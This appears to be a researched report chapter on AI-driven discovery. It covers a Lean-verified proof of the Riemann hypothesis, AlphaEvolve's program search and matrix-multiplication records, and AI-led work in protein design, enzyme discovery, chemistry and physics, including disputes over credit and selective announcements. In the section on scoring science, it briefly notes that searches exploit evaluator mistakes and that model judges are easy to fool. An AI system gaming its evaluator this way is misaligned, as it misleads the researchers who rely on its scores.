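The check on the theorem itself was unusually thorough. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof using Buzzard's four questions. The two organisations that maintain Lean and its shared mathematical library, Mathlib, backed the certification. Experts had already written and vetted a statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, so Alpöge had no opportunity to misstate it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

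Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, separately confirmed that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the verified results also include a generalised form of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, but not every broader version.

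A human proof announced on the same day shows how unusual this speed was. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a researcher at Stanford University, circulated a proof of the generalised hypothesis that he had reportedly developed without AI. IANS (2026) reports that mathematicians soon raised problems with the draft, some found with help from AI models. Without a Lean version, experts would have to work through those objections one at a time.

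The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize for Alpöge's proof. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. In December, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

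Buckmaster and Alpöge also returned to Navier–Stokes on 20 November, posting a 79-page paper that claims a blowup with no outside force, the case OpenAI had left open. But they did not include a file of numerical data needed to check a key step. Hindustan Times reported that they had promised to release the file and that nobody could fully check the result until then. This claim is therefore much less secure than the Riemann proof, although one of the two mathematicians announced both on the same day.

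### Proofs that people do not yet understand

Mathematicians read proofs partly to learn why a theorem is true, and the reason often suggests what to study next. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" about the Riemann proof but also found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He pointed out that nobody yet fully understands the proof. At a Royal Society meeting in London in late October, many mathematicians had already complained that AI companies were flooding the field with almost unreadable papers while keeping important details private.

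Alpöge agrees that his work is unfinished. He released only the Lean code because he thought it would be wrong to publish a huge, unreadable document, and he intends to write a proper account. Some press reports describe a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but International Business Times says Alpöge has apologised for joking about that figure.

Others have made quick progress in simplifying the argument. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic researchers, working with an AI agent, published a version of about 76,000 lines, according to Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted a 265-page guide, though a central part of the reasoning still depends on the code.

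On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note that reduces the hypothesis to a single inequality. She samples a weighted sum over certain primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. Each sample *j*⁴ gets a weight of 4*j*³, roughly the gap to the next fourth power. If the hypothesis were false, a zero in the wrong place would make this sum exceed a certain limit. A proof that the sum always stays within the limit would prove the hypothesis.

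Holtz does not prove that it stays within the limit, which MeteoWeb describes as the hardest part of the argument. That part still depends on the Lean proof. She wrote the note with help from ChatGPT, so AI is also speeding up the explanation of AI-generated proofs. Twelve days after the announcement, mathematicians had a few pages showing what they needed to understand, but still no readable proof of it.

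The theorem is no less certain if people don't understand its proof, but research could slow if people still choose the questions and can no longer follow the results well enough to choose good ones.

### Fields without a proof checker

Mathematical discoveries are no longer scarce. Even if only part of OpenAI's October collection survives scrutiny, the company released more solutions to open problems at once than mathematicians could read properly in months. People now need to check that the formal statements are right, explain the proofs and decide what to attempt next.

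Other sciences may not follow, because mistakes are unusually easy to reject in mathematics. If a model solves one problem in ten, a company can give it thousands of problems and keep the proofs that pass. The failures waste only computing time. A biology laboratory that spent three months testing each of a model's ideas could not tolerate the same success rate.

Checking also makes very long arguments possible. In a proof of 17 million lines, an error rate of one line in a million would leave 17 errors, any of which might invalidate the proof. Lean catches such errors, but a long chain of reasoning about a disease has no equivalent safeguard, and a false step near the beginning may go unnoticed until an expensive experiment fails. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that progress in fields with automatic evaluation does not transfer to tasks that require real-world experiments,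 according to Infobae.

The October release provides some evidence against such a sharp division. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, so if most of them are correct, the model can sustain long arguments without a machine checking the final version. Outsiders have not yet verified many of these papers, so the low number of retractions is weak evidence that they are correct. Even without Lean, mathematicians share a standard for judging proofs, which gives developers a more reliable training signal than the disputed standards of experimental science.

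Even the hardest of these problems was well defined, unlike open-ended research. It had been clear since 1859 exactly what a solution to the Riemann hypothesis would have to show, and Lean could check whether a proof was complete. Early success on this kind of work is expected on both the science-first and the generality-first path.

Timothy Gowers said in November that the companies had been demonstrating their models on harder and harder problems, and that this had "perhaps" reached its end because mathematicians considered the Riemann hypothesis the number one problem. Without an obvious next target, someone has to decide which new questions are worth asking, and they can't determine that from Lean or a list of famous conjectures.

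## Programs that search for better algorithms

Lean can only accept or reject a proof. For some other problems, a program can measure how good an answer is, for example by timing an algorithm or counting how many objects fit into a space. A search can then begin with a poor answer and improve it gradually, because the score shows which changes helped.

In evolutionary search guided by a large language model (LLM), the model proposes changes to candidate programs. Google DeepMind built one such system, FunSearch, in 2023. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes its more powerful successor, which has set records in mathematics and saved computing power in Google's data centres.

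### How the search works

One of AlphaEvolve's problems was the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the answer is six, the number of identical coins that fit around another. AlphaEvolve worked on the 11-dimensional version, where nobody knows the answer.

A person first writes an evaluator, a program that takes a candidate answer and returns a score. For the kissing number, it can check that no spheres overlap and then count them. The person also supplies a starting program, which can be very crude as long as it runs, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The search then repeats four steps:

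1. AlphaEvolve picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model proposes an edit, listing the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it, often beginning with easy tests so that bad programs drop out cheaply.
4. Promising programs go into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

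The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest-scoring ones, because the current best program may not lead to better ones. AlphaEvolve originally used two Gemini models, a fast one for most suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. Bad suggestions do little harm, since the evaluator gives them low scores.

For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve edits a program that searches for answers instead of editing the answer itself. Each new program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best answer found so far. Programs that are better at small refinements tend to replace those that made large gains early on.

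Novikov and colleagues list several differences from FunSearch:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many AI chips at once |
| Suggestions needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Leading general models, with better results from stronger ones |
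| Scores it can improve | One | Several at once |

The AlphaEvolve paper also reports tests with some of these parts removed. The system did much worse on matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem when the model received the same starting program every time. The improvement therefore depends on building on earlier attempts rather than making many independent guesses.

### Records in mathematics and savings at Google

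Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For the 11-dimensional kissing number, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

Many of the records that AlphaEvolve only matched are probably already the best possible. Its improvements on other records were often tiny. In a problem of Erdős's about how much two sets of numbers must overlap, it lowered the upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The success rate also applies only to problems that suit the method. Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records and advised on how to present them.

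Tao later worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a larger set of 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Tao says mathematicians can now quickly test a proposed inequality for counterexamples, which improves their intuition and helps them find rigorous proofs. Used this way, AlphaEvolve helps mathematicians investigate questions they already have.

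Google DeepMind also reports better lower bounds for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places. The result belongs to complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for any possible algorithm. These bounds limit how close an efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to get to the shortest route. Researchers often prove them using a gadget, a small structure that turns one hard problem into another. A program can check and score gadgets, so AlphaEvolve can search for one to use in proving a theorem about all efficient algorithms.

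The work on Google's own computers has clearer practical value. Google's data centres waste capacity when a machine runs out of memory but still has free processors, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing which machine should get each job. Engineers tested it in a simulator and on recent data that the search had not used, then deployed it in all of Google's data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

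AlphaEvolve also made one of the basic operations used to train Gemini 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%. The optimisation took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering. This is a case of an AI model helping to train its successors, but Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate and say each round of improvement takes months. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a chip design, but this is less impressive because the tools Google uses later in the design process independently caught the same waste.

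By May 2026 AlphaEvolve was in use well beyond Google. Google DeepMind reports that it cut errors by 30% in one task of a DNA-sequencing program and helped design quantum-computer circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. The delivery company FM Logistic used it to improve its routing by 10.4%. These figures come from Google and its customers, and they are hard to compare because some of the methods AlphaEvolve improved on had already received much more attention than others.

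### From 49 multiplications to 48

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Computers do this constantly in graphics, neural networks and many other applications. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by adding and subtracting some of the entries first.

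Strassen's method for multiplying 2×2 matrices also works on larger ones. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies the blocks in seven steps, and each step takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

Saving one multiplication matters because the saving compounds when the method is applied repeatedly. If each matrix has *n* rows and columns, where *n* = 4*ᵏ*, it can be divided into a 4×4 grid of blocks, and each block can be divided the same way, for *k* levels. The two methods then take 49*ᵏ* and 48*ᵏ* multiplications. Since *k* = log₄*n*, these totals equal *n* raised to the powers log₄49 ≈ 2.807 and log₄48 ≈ 2.792. For matrices with 1,024 rows, *k* is 5. The usual method takes over a billion multiplications, the 49-multiplication method takes about 282 million, and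 the 48-multiplication method takes about 255 million, almost 10% fewer than the 49-multiplication method.

AlphaEvolve began with a standard algorithm that adjusts the numbers in a candidate method until it nearly works. In 15 edits, it added random noise to widen the search and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values. The evaluator then rounded the numbers and required the method to be exactly right. It scored each program on the fewest multiplications it achieved and on how often it reached that number from different random starts.

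These totals leave out additions. Two levels of Strassen's original method take 198 additions for a pair of 4×4 matrices. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications that takes 284 additions and other fast operations. Replacing one multiplication with 86 fast operations makes sense only when the matrix entries are large blocks, which take much more work to multiply than to add.

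### Was the 48-multiplication method new?

Novikov and colleagues present the method as the first improvement on Strassen's in this setting for 56 years. Methods for multiplying 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they fail when the entries are themselves matrices, so nobody can use them repeatedly on larger matrices. In 2022 an earlier DeepMind system also found a method with 47 multiplications, but it is limited to a number system with two elements, 0 and 1.

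A more serious objection is that someone else may have reached 48 multiplications first. Dumas and colleagues point out that Igor Kaporin announced a similar result in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve's. Kaporin used nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical technique, so if his result counts, the problem also did not need a language model.

However, Kaporin's method requires complex numbers, while AlphaEvolve's can be rewritten without them. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) showed this within weeks in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They changed the coordinates in AlphaEvolve's method so that it used only fractions, which lets it work on ordinary numbers without the extra computation of complex arithmetic. AlphaEvolve therefore found something new and useful, but the claim that it ended 56 years without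 progress is too strong.

### The bound of August 2026

An exponent of 2.792 was well above the theoretical record. Mathematicians use ω for the lowest exponent that any method can approach on very large matrices. It must be at least 2, because the answer alone has *n*² entries, and many researchers hope that it is exactly 2. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

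This result differs in kind from the 48-multiplication method, which a programmer can write down and use. The bound proves that algorithms with a certain exponent exist, but they would be useful only for impossibly large matrices. Even if every other factor in the running time stayed the same, the new exponent would reduce the work for matrices with a million rows by only about 0.2%.

Every improvement to the bound in the past 40 years has used the laser method. Roughly, the method starts with an algebraic object that takes few operations to compute, combines many copies of it, and discards parts until only separate matrix multiplications remain. The bound depends on which parts it keeps, and choosing them is an optimisation problem. Any solution that satisfies the constraints proves a valid bound, and a better solution proves a better bound.

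People made the largest contribution to the new bound. They rewrote the optimisation problem so that AI chips could work on many parts of it at once, which let them increase the number of adjustable values from about 25,000 to nearly 7 million. They then improved the bound by about 0.000097 using gradient descent, the technique that trains neural networks. AlphaEvolve rewrote their optimisation program, with each attempt taking about five hours on one chip. This raised the total improvement to about 0.000162, so AlphaEvolve contributed about 40% of the gain. A separate program confirmed the result using exact fractions to rule out rounding errors.

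Dupont and colleagues note that their improvement is similar in size to most others since 1990, but they expect larger ones to require new mathematical ideas. *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024), which introduced the method behind the previous record, supports this expectation. It explains that this form of the laser method can never prove a bound below 2.3078. Reaching that limit would take about 390 more improvements of the same size. Going below it would require a different starting object or a different method, and an evaluator built around the current method can't score either.

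### What people still supply

AlphaEvolve can set records without general competence because the search doesn't require it to handle an unfamiliar office task or understand what a customer wants. It also needs little research judgement, since people choose the question and the evaluator determines whether an answer is good enough.

People also decide whether AlphaEvolve should change an answer directly, change a program that constructs one, or change a program that searches for one, and different problems suit different choices. For some matrix sizes, researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program. People supplied part of the approach and wrote the check on its answers, so the records are not quite autonomous discoveries.

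AlphaEvolve did worse when it used only a small model, although FunSearch had gained nothing from larger ones. General knowledge of programming and mathematics seems to help a model propose useful edits, which could support the view that general competence will come first. But the 2025 results came from Gemini 2.0 models, which several stronger generations have since replaced, so the general ability required was not very high.

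### How much of science can have a score

AlphaEvolve could automate a large part of research if most scientific questions had a good evaluator. Novikov and colleagues call the need for an evaluator the system's main limitation. They say that many problems in mathematics and computing have one, but that in the natural sciences researchers can simulate or automate only some experiments. They don't estimate what share of all scientific questions have a good evaluator.

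The 2026 applications extend the method to other sciences. In genomics, AlphaEvolve improved software that corrects errors in DNA sequences. It did not run experiments on cells or choose which disease to study. Much of science depends on software like this, so improving it could speed up many fields while scientists still decide how to use it.

Most laboratories work too slowly to test the thousands of candidates this kind of search needs, which is one obstacle to extending it. A simulator could avoid the wait, as it did for Google's data centres, but it has to be accurate. Google could check its simulator against real machines, but a simulated cell may leave out the process a biologist is trying to discover.

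A harder problem is that much research has no score to maximise, and faster computers or better laboratory robots would not change that. The team mentioned earlier, which suspects that a chatbot follows instructions less well when they are in the middle of a long document, wants to know whether the effect is real. Finding no effect would be just as good an answer. An evaluator could measure the size of the effect, but a search that maximised it would look for the documents that made the chatbot fail most often.

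Language models could judge ideas that no ordinary program can score. AlphaEvolve already lets them judge qualities such as a program's simplicity, although Novikov and colleagues have not optimised it for judging research ideas. They suggest that a model could assess high-level ideas first and a program could then score the resulting code. But a search tends to exploit an evaluator's mistakes, and a model judging a research idea is much easier to fool than a program checking whether spheres overlap.

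AI research has unusually many natural measures of success, such as the speed of a program or the accuracy of a trained model, and many machine-learning tasks come with a fixed score. If AI companies could turn most of their research into problems that can be scored this way, they could automate it while their systems were still poor at ordinary work. The same would not be true of biology or medicine. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time shows that this process has started, but it is a long way from automating most AI research.

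The same method can also automate parts of ordinary jobs, such as planning FM Logistic's delivery routes. Relying on an evaluator gives research no special advantage, since some business problems are easy to score and some scientific ones are almost impossible to score. If most research is hard to score, further progress depends on AI systems that can work out what would count as a good answer, and if that skill comes only with broad competence, AI is more likely to become generally competent before it automates research. AlphaEvolve's records don't show whether the skill requires broad competence, because people had defined what counted as a good answer before each search began.

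## Discoveries in the natural sciences: specialised models and general language models

Answering most questions in biology, chemistry and physics requires experiments or observations, which are slower and messier than running an evaluator program. Two kinds of AI have still contributed to discoveries in these fields. A specialised scientific model learns from one kind of data, such as protein structures or weather records, and does one family of tasks. A general language model can read papers, write code and plan studies in almost any field, and can use specialised models as tools.

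Jonah Cool of Anthropic made a similar distinction in Fortune (2026). He called the achievement of AlphaFold, the best-known specialised model, "incredible", but said his company wanted to embed AI in scientists' daily work at every stage of research.

### What specialised models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold compares a protein's amino acid sequence with related sequences from other organisms and predicts where the atoms will be. The related sequences help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein often mutate together. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

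Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that biologists had spent decades working out. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes the model's strength to this narrow, specialised data. Few other fields have so many solved examples of a single problem, which limits where the approach can be used.

Scientists have used AlphaFold to find things they were already looking for. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing technique CRISPR, wanted to find more of the bacterial enzymes behind such techniques. Biologists usually search databases for similar amino-acid sequences, but this can miss distant relatives that have kept the same shape while their sequences changed. Doudna's group combined AlphaFold2's predicted structures with older software and found previously unknown Cas13 enzymes, according to the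 Innovative Genomics Institute.

Drug companies also use such predictions. Isomorphic Labs, a Google DeepMind spin-off, has developed its own successor to AlphaFold 3 and has 17 candidate drugs in development, according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. None is yet a medicine, so it's too early to tell how much the better predictions improve the later, more expensive stages of drug development.

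Evo 2 works roughly like a language model for DNA. Given a stretch of DNA, it predicts which of the four letters, or nucleotides, comes next, so researchers can use it to identify unusual mutations or write new sequences. Its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from all domains of life. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* describes how researchers used it to design complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and then built working phages from them. Some differ so much from any known phage that biologists would classify them as new species.

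Specialised models can also make evaluator-driven search practical in a laboratory, because they need far fewer candidates than AlphaEvolve. In *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*, Singh, Lane and colleagues describe a system in which AI models propose changes to an enzyme, robots make and test the variants, and the measurements guide the next round. CABBI (2025), a US bioenergy research centre, reports that the system needed fewer than 500 variants for each of two enzymes, over four rounds in four weeks. One enzyme became 16 times as active and the other 26 times as active.

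Singh and colleagues' system removes the need for human judgement, as they say, but only once someone has supplied a starting protein and a measurable goal. Someone must also choose the protein or genome for AlphaFold and Evo 2, which can't determine which ones are worth studying.

### AI systems that propose hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist, first described in 2025, uses many copies of the company's general model Gemini to generate, criticise and improve hypotheses. In its best-known test, biologists at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of mobile DNA spread between very different bacteria. Its top suggestion was that the DNA takes tails from various phages. The biologists had already found this experimentally but had not published it.

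This was weaker evidence than it first seemed, because the biologists had given the system one of their earlier papers, which contained part of the answer. The system still had to connect that part to the new question, which is useful to scientists but less impressive than reaching the hypothesis from scratch.

Robin, built by the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse in 2025, covered more stages. People gave it a disease, dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature, suggested helping cells in the retina to clear debris, and proposed drugs and experiments. FutureHouse's scientists ran the experiments and Robin analysed the data. It identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which made the cells clear more debris. This result was in cells, and most drugs that look promising at that stage never help patients.

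A later system from the same group, Kosmos, takes a dataset and a broad goal and works for up to 12 hours. Independent scientists judged about 79% of the statements in its reports to be accurate. A scientist who doesn't know which fifth of a report is wrong has to check all of it, which uses up some of the time saved. Of the seven discoveries its developers highlighted, three repeated findings that people had already made.

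### General models that run specialised ones

Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins, expects AI-driven biology to have three layers: a general model that plans the work, specialised models that make predictions and designs, and an automated laboratory that measures the results. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a test of this arrangement. The task was to design binders, small proteins that latch onto a target protein, as many medicines do.

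Anthropic's staff chose the targets and wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (word fragments). Claude then worked for one or two days without scientific guidance. It chose where on each target the proteins should attach, generated designs with publicly available specialised models, and screened out the weaker ones. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound.

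The success rate was about 27%, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic calls typical. The comparison is rough because Claude could use up to 12,500 hours on advanced chips in a single session, and the typical figure pools many kinds of project. The long prompt may also have contained a good deal of expert method. As The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out, the results come from Anthropic and have had no outside peer review, although other companies made the laboratory measurements.

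Even so, in the test a general model did work that usually takes a specialist weeks. Claude did much of the work of the person who runs the specialised models, though it did not replace the models themselves.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running its Mythos 5 model had found a previously undescribed enzyme system in phages. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

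*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Biologists usually look for such systems with software that sorts sequences by features chosen in advance. According to the paper, this software misses unusual features that nobody thought to list. An expert can spot them by reading the sequences but cannot read billions of sequences, so the researchers hoped that language models could.

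Anthropic gave the agents a research brief and access to a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. One agent planned and ran each task, and another reviewed it. Agents could open new tasks as they went. The run took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). The agents collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

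One agent made the discovery during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, then compared them with systems biologists already knew and searched published papers for earlier descriptions before filing a report. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene, and 3 to 21 copies of a DNA unit about 200 nucleotides long. CRISPR also has an array of repeats, which is how biologists first noticed it.

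Anthropic's scientists then found that the array produces separate short RNA molecules. In published data from an infected bacterium, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA after 15 minutes, so the array probably does something for the phage, though nobody knows what. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs, and they have no evidence that ART can edit genes. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that people did all the laboratory work.

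Some biologists thought the announcement overstated the importance of an early step. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* quotes a widely shared post arguing that finding a cluster of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, quoted by Scripps News, thought that using a broad direction to judge what was interesting in the data was "a real shift", although most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

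### Four years of earlier work in Copenhagen

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His team nicknamed them "jumbotrons", after the very large phages that carry them, and had noticed the repeats more than a year before Anthropic did. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he and many others already knew about the systems.

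Part of the system had also been published before. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper that described one of the enzymes and the non-coding DNA beside it. If ART was new to the literature, the new part was recognising that this DNA contains repeats and belongs with the enzyme and the neighbouring gene. Anthropic said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

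Mestre had used Claude for years and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre accepts that he can't show otherwise. He told CNN he thinks it more plausible that the search involved much more human direction and prior knowledge than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

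Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, and their initial report did not include the exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author used to work in Doudna's laboratory. Such researchers know which enzyme families are likely to be worth searching, but that doesn't show that they steered the agents towards this particular system.

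Yoon and colleagues offer evidence on the other side. Their records of the agent's session show that it examined the DNA directly, and they identify signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it more likely that the model recognised the pattern in the DNA instead of remembering Mestre's description, but it doesn't explain why the agent was looking at that enzyme. The systems are rare, and Mestre doubted that agents could find them so quickly. He also found it striking that the agents had turned to the same 2022 data on phage RNA that his team had analysed a year earlier.

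If Mestre's account is right, his team made the finding before Anthropic and deserves credit for it. But a rediscovery can still show what a model can do. If the agents had no help from his work, they took less than a day to complete an early step in a project that had occupied an expert team for years. To judge whether they had help, outsiders would need the full prompts, the session records and Mestre's unpublished work. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) notes that nobody outside can yet compare the two sets of evidence.

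### A chemical reaction in 31 days

Google DeepMind and Molecule.one, a Polish start-up, gave AI more freedom to choose the research question. They combined Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, a platform that controls Molecule.one's robotic laboratory, and asked the system to pick a promising research direction. The only detailed account comes from Inc. Russia, so this case is less certain than the enzyme case.

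The AI proposed a way to form carbon-carbon bonds by removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule. Drug chemists often need these bonds, and making them usually takes several separate steps. The AI proposed carrying out the steps one after another in the same vessel. The system took half an hour to plan 384 experiments, which the robots then ran.

Most of the reactions failed. Chemists found that some of the starting materials were incompatible and helped correct the conditions. After 31 days, the project had made 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. The method uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative.

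Absence from two catalogues is weak evidence that a compound is new, since chemists have described far more compounds than companies sell. The method is the more valuable result, but nobody has yet tested whether it works on an industrial scale. The human correction also matters in judging how close this came to research automation. The AI system chose the direction and most of the design, but people found at least one of the reasons for the poor first results. Diagnosing a failed experiment is a central part of research, and a shortage of robots can't explain why the system needed help with it.

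### A theory of quantum gravity

One claimed result in physics has neither a laboratory test nor a Lean proof to support it. On 25 November, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, the long-standing attempt to combine Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. Calculations in this area tend to produce infinite answers, but IO+ reports that the preprint claims finite ones for space without matter. Chandrasekaran worked extensively with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens, nearly twice as many as Anthropic's whole enzyme search. OpenAI provided the computing power.

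The theory reproduces the known formula for black hole entropy, including a correction to it, and Einstein's equations at low energies. Any serious theory of quantum gravity has to pass these tests. Passing them is encouraging, but the theory's author knew the right answers in advance, so this is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist, pointed out problems that he attributed to the use of AI, and Peter Woit, a mathematician and critic of speculative physics, called the preprint a "publicity stunt".

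OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the perseverance behind the work. Perseverance matters less in a field where errors in a long argument can go unnoticed for some time. Until specialists have worked through the preprint, it is evidence that a physicist and a general model can produce a detailed theory together, but little evidence that they can produce a correct one.

### Who did what

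The table separates the stages of each case. Its entries for the enzyme and chemistry cases come from accounts by the companies involved or from press reports of those accounts.

| Case | Who chose the question | Who designed the test | Who ran it | Who confirmed the result | Did a person have it first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-scientist: how mobile DNA spreads | Biologists | Biologists | Biologists | Biologists, before the AI suggested it | Yes, unpublished |
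| Robin: a drug for an eye disease | People chose the disease | Robin | FutureHouse's scientists | The same team, in cells | FutureHouse knew of no earlier proposal of this drug |
| Claude: protein binders | Anthropic's staff chose the targets | Claude designed the proteins; people chose the laboratory tests | Two outside companies | The same two companies | Binders already existed for many targets, but not these designs |
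| Claude: enzyme system | Anthropic chose the enzyme family; agents chose the lead | Agents for the database search; scientists for the laboratory work | Agents, then scientists | Anthropic's scientists, only in part | Mestre says yes, unpublished |
| Gemini 4 Argon: chemical reaction | The AI system, from a broad brief | The AI system, with corrections from chemists | A robotic laboratory | The project's own team | No earlier claim reported |
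| GPT-6 Astra: quantum gravity | Probably Chandrasekaran | No experiment | Chandrasekaran and the model, by calculation | Nobody yet | No earlier claim reported |

AI systems now do some of the work of choosing questions and designing and running tests, but every confirmation in these cases has come from people. The choice of question, shown in the first column, has changed most since 2025. Biologists gave the co-scientist a specific puzzle, but in 2026 Anthropic's agents chose which oddity to pursue and the Gemini system chose its own line of research. Confirmation is strongest when it comes from people outside the AI company, as with the binders.

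### The missing failures

These cases are a poor guide to how often AI succeeds, because companies choose which results to announce. Suppose one company tests ten of its model's ideas, another tests a thousand, and each finds two that work. Both can announce two discoveries, even though the first model's ideas are a hundred times as likely to succeed.

The agents in the enzyme search filed 19 reports, and the one that became famous was presumably among the most striking. To estimate how reliable the agents are, a reader would need to know how many of the other 18 described something real and new, and how many similar searches Anthropic had run. The announcement describes ART as a result from one of the group's first research programmes, so there were others.

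Companies also have reasons to emphasise their best results. Anthropic was preparing to go public when it announced ART, and shares in gene-editing companies fell soon afterwards. The result may still be correct, but it is unwise to treat companies' announcements as a fair sample of their results.

The binder test is more informative because Anthropic counted the failures. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein was confirmed to bind. For TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, the stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded, and Anthropic doesn't know why. These details let a reader estimate how the models would do on a new target, at least if it resembled the well-studied ones in the test. Adamczewski and Bloom's fixed list of 68 open problems allowed a similar estimate for mathematics. Experimental science has no equally well-known test in which people choose the questions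 in advance, give the AI system a budget and publish every outcome.

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) calls the evidence that AI systems can propose a hypothesis, test it by experiment and then improve it "still often anecdotal". Each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative, so it is hard for a system to learn from its mistakes and for outsiders to measure its success rate.

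Announcements can also understate AI's contribution. Mestre said he had "completely switched" his way of doing science because of Claude, which he used to write code and draft manuscripts. If his team had published first, few people would have counted its work as an AI discovery. This kind of help may speed up more research than the famous cases do, although it leaves people in charge.

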